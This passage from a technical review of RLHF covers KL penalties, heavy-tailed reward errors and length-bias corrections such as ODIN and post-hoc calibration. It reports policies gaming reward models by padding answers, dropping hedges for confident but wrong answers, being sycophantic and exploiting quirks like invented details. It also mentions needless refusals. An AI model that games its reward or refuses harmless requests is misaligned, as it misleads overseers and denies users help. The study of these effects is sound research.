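where π* is the exact optimum given earlier and Z its normalising constant. Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means matching π*, and π* keeps some probability on every response that the reference model might write. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

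In their account, RLHF can fail because the reward is wrong, which makes the target policy wrong, or because training doesn't reach the target. Over-optimisation is mostly the first kind of failure, and the breakdown of a training run is the second. A larger β moves the target closer to the reference model, but it doesn't correct the reward or guarantee that training reaches the target.

### Heavy-tailed errors

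*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty, while being no more useful than the reference model.

For example, suppose the reference model's chance of writing a response that scores above t is 1/t², and that the highest scores are all errors. One policy copies the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise writes responses that score above 10,000. Its average reward is at least about 100 points higher than the reference model's, at a KL divergence of only 0.13. Another policy copies the reference model except once in 1,000 times, when it writes a response that scores above a million. It gains at least 1,000 points at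 a KL divergence of 0.02. The second policy gains more reward with less divergence, so no fixed β can prevent this kind of gain. Both policies are almost as useful as the reference model because they nearly always behave like it.

This isn't possible when scores are normally distributed. If 1% of the policy's responses score ten standard deviations above the average, the policy gains 0.1 points with a divergence of 0.48. Getting the same gain from responses twenty standard deviations above the average requires a divergence of 0.99.

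Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, the optimal policy's usefulness can grow without limit as the penalty weakens. They searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found results consistent with light tails, so heavy-tailed errors probably don't explain the over-optimisation that other researchers have observed. But light tails don't rule out ordinary over-optimisation. If padding makes answers worse and always earns an extra point, the error is never larger than one point, yet weakening the penalty still makes padded answers more common.

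### Minority preferences

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the problem comes from errors in the reward. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a problem that remains even when the reward represents people's preferences exactly. They want the policy to write each answer as often as people prefer it, so if 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, it should write A 70% of the time. Under the KL penalty with β = 1, the policy's odds of writing A rather than B are instead the odds from people's preferences multiplied by the odds from the reference model. If the reference model writes A once for every 99 times it writes B, the policy writes A in only 2.3% of the cases where it writes one of the two.

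Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form preference collapse, in which the policy almost never writes the answer that a minority prefers. The collapse is total only if the reference model gives one of the two answers zero probability. The policy matches the split in preferences exactly only if β = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to write either answer. Lowering β doesn't help, because a small β makes the policy write the majority's choice almost every time, as with the long response in the earlier example.

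When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest that differences in length may be responsible. If each token has a probability of one half, a response with 20 extra tokens is about a million times less likely. This makes the measurement hard to interpret, because people can express the same opinion in a vast number of ways. One long answer in favour of tea may be extremely improbable even if the model recommends tea half the time. Showing that an opinion has disappeared would require adding up the probabilities of all responses that express it.

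The first remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimal probabilities proportional to exp(r). On OPT-1.3B this produced nonsense, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 under the KL penalty, because nearly all possible token strings are meaningless and the reward model still gives them some probability. The final version uses the entropy bonus only for responses that are likely enough under the reference model and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These figures don't measure agreement with people's preferences.

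### Bounded and reshaped rewards

Limiting the range of the reward removes heavy tails, since no error can be larger than the range, but it doesn't remove a bias within that range. In the earlier example about boiling an egg, a useful fact raised the score from 1.0 to 1.4, and filler raised it to 2.0. Passing these scores through tanh gives 0.76, 0.89 and 0.96. The bonus for filler falls from 0.6 to 0.08, but the bonus for the fact also falls, from 0.4 to 0.12, and the padded answer still scores highest. This agrees with NVIDIA's result, in which bounded rewards kept a run stable for longer while its style-corrected score declined.

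Moskovitz and colleagues also tried penalising the squared distance between each reward and its target, which did worse than their best constrained methods. One reason may be that their procedure penalises individual rewards instead of their average. A response gets 1 for matching the intended purpose and 0 for missing it, and the target is 0.48. The penalty is 0.27 for a match and 0.23 for a miss, so the reshaped reward is slightly higher for a miss.

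### Which faults the regularisers affect

The claim that these problems persist is best supported for length growth and over-optimisation under an ordinary KL penalty. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty's coefficient, responses still ended up longer than before training. There is almost no evidence either way on whether reward concentration and reward-model collapse persist. In the table, "untested" means none of the experiments discussed so far measured the effect.

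| Regulariser | Length growth | Reward concentration | Reward-model collapse | Over-optimisation | Training collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Helped clearly on one of three datasets | Untested | Cannot help, since it acts later | Helped up to a point | Not enough: runs with it still collapsed |
| Constrained RLHF | Untested | Untested | Cannot help, since it acts later | Helped | Untested |
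| Text loss on hidden states | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helped | Untested |
| InfoRM | Helped, but content varied | Untested | Untested | Helped | Untested |
| Ensembles | Depended on how the scores were combined | Untested | Untested | Helped, but did not eliminate it | Untested |
| Bounded rewards | Untested | Untested, but can narrow the gaps between high scores | Cannot help if applied after the reward model's training | Mixed | Delayed it |

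## Correcting for length

Unlike these regularisers, length corrections target length directly. They estimate how much of a response's score comes from its length and subtract that amount. Each correction requires an assumption about how much length should affect the score, usually that it should have no effect.

### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers often judge these corrections by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a system's responses with a baseline's. If the judge likes long responses, the ordinary win rate flatters a wordy system. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) therefore fits a regression to the judge's choices:

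log odds of choosing the system = a + b · tanh(ΔL/s) + c · d(x).

Here ΔL is how much longer the system's response is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and d(x) is the difficulty of the prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the rate the regression predicts when ΔL is zero.

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, and ignore difficulty. The system would then win 69% of the time when its response is longer by s, compared with 55% at equal length.

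The adjustment discounts everything in the judge's choices that varies with length, including credit for useful content that took more words, but the adjusted win rate still depends somewhat on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as it followed instructions to write at different lengths.

### A fixed charge per token

The simplest correction subtracts a constant for every token:

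corrected score = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens).

This assumes that each token inflates the score by the same amount, whatever the prompt and however long the response already is. In the example about boiling an egg, a useful fact added 0.4 points and filler added 0.6. Suppose the fact takes 20 tokens and the filler 100. A penalty of 0.006 per token cancels the filler's bonus and leaves the fact with 0.28 points. But if the fact took 70 tokens, its penalty would be 0.42, and the policy would score higher by leaving it out.

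Singhal and colleagues' length penalty for PPO failed on two of three datasets. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) added the same penalty to the DPO loss in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Responses became shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward on the policy's own responses. In one summarization setting, the win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%. Lamparth and colleagues, who report these figures, estimate that the fall is statistically significant, though Park and colleagues did not think so. GPT-4 was the judge, and a bias toward longer summaries could explain part of the fall.

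### A separate expert or output for length

Shen and colleagues train two reward models together and multiply their outputs, a technique called a product of experts:

combined score = softmax(log r_main + log r_length).

The preference loss applies to the combined score of the main expert and the length expert. If the length expert already accounts for a preference, teaching the main expert about length as well would barely reduce the loss. Policy training then uses only the main expert.

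The loss has no term that makes the second expert learn length, so Shen and colleagues rely on handicaps. The second expert has 560 million parameters against the main expert's 7 billion, a higher learning rate, and random noise added to its input to obscure the meaning. The small size seems to matter. When they tested different sizes, the length expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. Always choosing the longer response would be right about 58% of the time on a version of the same data, so the large expert must have learned some content too, which would be lost when the expert is discarded.

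The correction removed only part of the length bias. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one reward model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. A policy trained with the main expert wrote responses about 15% shorter than ordinary PPO's, but still 14% to 16% longer than before training. People preferred its responses to ordinary PPO's, giving it a win rate of 57.5% with ties counted as half a win.

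*ODIN* (2024) uses one reward model with two output layers, or heads. One head learns a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Leaving out the weights and a term that keeps the heads distinct, the loss is

−log σ(gap in r_Q + r_L) + |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L),

where ρ is the correlation with response length L across a batch. The first term fits the preferences, the second pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero, and the third pulls the length score towards length. Policy training uses only the quality head.

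In the original experiments, policies trained with *ODIN* scored higher than other policies with responses of the same length, including some trained with clipped rewards or a length penalty. Later results are weaker. On WebGPT, a policy trained with a re-implementation of *ODIN* won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%, with responses of 206 tokens against 261. Kim and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for *ODIN*, against 19.0% for the ordinary reward model. Their *ODIN* policy did worse than the model it started from, so the training run may have failed.

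The quality head assumes that good responses are no longer than bad ones on average. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) found that on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, both two-head training and balancing the data by length more than doubled the reward model's failure rate. The paper's alternative keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. A policy trained this way won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, and its responses were shorter.

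### Fitting the bias as a curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They plot its scores against length, estimate the average score at each length, and subtract that:

corrected score = r(x, y) − γ · (average score at that length).

The method estimates the average by fitting a line to the responses closest in length, giving closer ones more weight. Repeating the fit along the range of lengths produces a curve. With γ = 1, the correction removes the whole curve, which assumes that average true quality is the same at every length.

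According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the original results, the correction raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points across 33 reward models, and DPO on the corrected scores raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, learn the curve with a small neural network and then train the reward model against it. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. The small network sees only a response's length and learns to output a number b(L) that correlates with the reward model's score as strongly as possible. The two then take turns, eight steps at a time. The network updates its curve, and the reward model minimises

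preference loss + |ρ(r, b(L))|.

The table gives results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. Win rates are length-controlled and measured against the supervised fine-tuned model.

| Reward model | Accuracy, preferred response longer | Accuracy, preferred response shorter | Win rate, best of 8 | Win rate, DPO | Mean tokens, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% | 254 |
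| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% | 227 |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% | 174 |

The fitted curve narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8%. It also had the highest win rates with Gemma2-9B, by 3.2 points for best-of-8 and 1.5 for DPO. Zhao and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for these figures and acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers.

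A fixed penalty per token can overcorrect long texts if the length bias levels off. In the experiment, scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. If the bias reaches one point at 100 tokens and stays there, a penalty of 0.01 points per token is right for short answers but subtracts 3 points from a 300-token response and 40 from a 4,000-token report. The experiment covered responses of up to about 300 tokens, so the curve for longer texts is unknown.

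### Changing the comparisons or the hidden states

Other corrections change the training data or the reward model's internal representations. Kim and colleagues add pairs with the same content at different lengths, or different content at the same length, so that the labels no longer support a preference for length alone. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and shortened responses. The method depends on the rewrites keeping the content fixed.

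*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal regulariser:

loss = preference loss + λ · MMD.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. Here the penalty uses it to compare the reward model's representations of responses that differ in an unwanted feature, such as short and long ones. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalty enforces only a necessary condition for ignoring the feature. For example, a model that rewarded length in recipes and punished it in jokes could also satisfy the penalty if the two effects cancelled. In their PPO results on restaurant and film reviews, one version reduced bias and improved accuracy. Another lowered accuracy on film reviews by up to 21 points, though some of the ordinary models there were already below 50%.

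*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2026) holds the response fixed and varies the prompt. The reward model learns, for instance, that a response fits a plain request better than the same request with a word limit that the response breaks:

P(x fits y better than x′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x′, y)).

Both scores are for the same text, so its length can't determine which score is higher unless the prompt mentions length. The method assumes that a model that understands explicit requests about length will stop using length as a stand-in for quality. Policies trained with PPO on its scores did better than the baseline.

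Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's hidden states. They average the difference between the states for long and short responses to the same prompt, scale the result to a unit vector v, and replace each state h with h − (h · v)v. This works if length is represented along a single direction that encodes nothing else useful.

### Length traded for accuracy and confidence

A correction that removes length bias can still make the policy worse. A reward model usually has several biases, and a policy that can no longer raise its reward through length may exploit another bias instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

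They tested it with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a recent 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and general instructions as prompts. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four runs at each setting. After training, they asked each policy 1,000 TriviaQA questions and had it state how likely its answer was to be right.

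| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

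The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also got far more trivia questions wrong and became slightly more confident. Neither change occurred in training without the penalty, so RLHF alone did not cause them. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would still have called the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to the policy dropping hedges. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and hedges add words, so a length penalty increases the incentive to drop them. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the policy's reward came to depend more on confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and falling accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase. Dropping hedges doesn't obviously explain why the policy got questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

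The penalty was also strong. At λ = 8, a response gains four points by being 50 tokens shorter, a gap that corresponds to a 98% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. A penalty that large could damage a policy without shifting any optimization pressure onto confidence. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but weaker evidence that substitution caused the harm.

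The damage varied between runs, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8. Most changes at λ = 4 were too small to distinguish from chance. The study used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and capped training responses at 256 tokens.

A length penalty might also lead a policy to substitute sycophancy for length, because sycophantic responses can be shorter. In 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the GRPO runs, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned an answer when a user objected.

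Other work gives some support for the general idea. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) trained three models with PPO and a length penalty, and their win rates still declined late in training. The remaining fault was excessive caution, including needless refusals, which the penalty did not correct. The paper did not measure whether the penalty had increased this caution. A separate audit of the Skywork reward model found 10 features that the model rewarded but a language-model judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details, so a policy has biases other than length to exploit.

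### A calibration that worked only between prompts

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the calibration from Huang, Qiu and colleagues on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had measured. They generated 64 responses to each prompt with a small Llama model, then selected the response that each reward model scored highest, with and without the calibration.

Calibration cut the average absolute correlation between score and length, pooled across AlpacaEval prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037, almost eliminating the bias by that measure. However, correlations within individual prompts followed a different pattern, and choosing the best of 64 responses depends only on how scores compare within a prompt.

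| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval: before, after | Win rate against uncalibrated choice | Same-prompt correlation, GSM8K: before, after | GSM8K accuracy: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17, 0.05 | 50.4% | 0.30, 0.02 | 32.8%, 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06, −0.10 | 48.7% | 0.03, 0.15 | 71.5%, 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13, −0.07 | 50.1% | 0.02, 0.11 | 68.3%, 68.3% |
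| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07, −0.14 | 48.2% | −0.01, 0.13 | 71.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09, −0.23 | 51.2% | −0.02, 0.07 | 65.8%, 66.2% |

On AlpacaEval, the correlations for all four newer models ended up negative, although one was already negative. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, all five ended up positive.

Subtracting the average score at each length can create a length bias within prompts where there was none. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 tokens that both score 0, and another has responses of 200 and 300 tokens that both score 2. Scores do not vary with length within either prompt, but the pooled correlation between length and score is 0.71. The average score is 0 at 100 tokens, 1 at 200 and 2 at 300. Subtracting these averages gives the first prompt's responses 0 and −1, and the second's 1 and 0. The pooled correlation is now zero, but within each prompt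 the longer response scores one point lower than the shorter one. If harder mathematics problems have longer solutions and lower scores, the same subtraction would instead create a preference for length, which may be what happened on GSM8K.

*ODIN* and the method from Zhao and colleagues also compute their correlations over batches that mix prompts, so the same error could affect both. The re-test did not include them.

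The losses were mostly small. AlpacaEval win rates ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, and the largest loss was a 3.6-point drop in GSM8K accuracy for one model. Lamparth and colleagues used γ = 1 throughout without tuning it for each reward model, as the original implementation did.

Fein and colleagues' edit to the hidden states did better. On AlpacaEval, it moved the same-prompt correlation towards zero for all five models. It won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four of them, but 46.2% for the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues found the direction by comparing responses to the same prompt, which fits the explanation above. But Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

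### Why a fixed test set can't show where a bias went

Most benchmarks test reward models on a fixed set of responses. Policy training produces new responses, which depend on both the reference model and the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed set can therefore give identical results for a correction that works and one that does harm.

Their construction gives each response three features: length, stated confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters. The correction removes length from the sum. The features are uncorrelated in the test set, so the corrected score has no correlation with length. Its correlation with quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71, which makes the correction look like an improvement.

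We now train policies from four reference models whose features are normally distributed but correlated in different ways. At the exact optimum, removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by β. The table uses β = 1 and features with variance 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
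|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the reference model's longer responses hedge more, so rewarding length had kept confidence down. Without that reward, confidence rises, and quality falls a little because longer responses were slightly better. The test-set scores are the same in all four rows. Adding more test responses or knowing the true quality of each one wouldn't distinguish the rows, because they differ in the reference model.

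The table reverses one sign from the original proof, in which length and confidence are positively correlated and confidence falls. Lamparth and colleagues count that fall as substitution too, since their definition covers any change in another irrelevant feature when quality does not improve. This is broader than the word "substitution" suggests, because a policy that exploits confidence less has not moved its effort onto confidence.

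The theorem also has an exception when the test responses come from the reference model itself and β is known. A developer can then reweight the responses by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do, though the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference model rarely writes. The theorem shows that fixed test sets can mislead, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n and 0.61 with results under PPO.

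To tell the outcomes apart, a developer can optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, using short training runs or best-of-n. The developer then compares the two policies' responses on true quality and on every other feature a policy might exploit. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more unrelated reference models. If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction to help find out why. If quality improves at half strength, the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, length probably carried real information about quality.

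A second theorem proves that these measurements are sufficient, but it follows almost directly from the definitions, which classify outcomes by the same quantities. In practice, true quality is hard to measure, and developers train reward models when they have no reliable measure of it. MMLU scores would not have revealed the harm in the GRPO experiment. Measuring a panel of features also can't rule out substitution onto a feature outside the panel.

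### What the survey of 30 methods implies

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting reward or preference biases, most of them about length, and found that none reported all of it.

Five works showed quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the re-test of calibration and hidden-state editing. Twelve others reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. These include Shen and colleagues, *ODIN*, Kim and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues. The remaining thirteen either did not measure the correction's effect on policy quality or did not isolate it.

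The survey casts doubt on the claim that a correction removed length bias without making anything else worse. It does not show that these methods fail, since a missing measurement is not a bad result and the twelve sets of improved policies are some evidence that corrections help. Most of the methods involved in the five declines also improved results elsewhere. For example, Singhal and colleagues' data balancing did worse on RLCD but better on Stack.

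A few papers measured more than the usual scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026) also tracked refusals of harmless requests when its corrected reward model chose among several responses. In that test, refusals were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with the ordinary reward model, a small increase. The length-controlled win rate after DPO rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.
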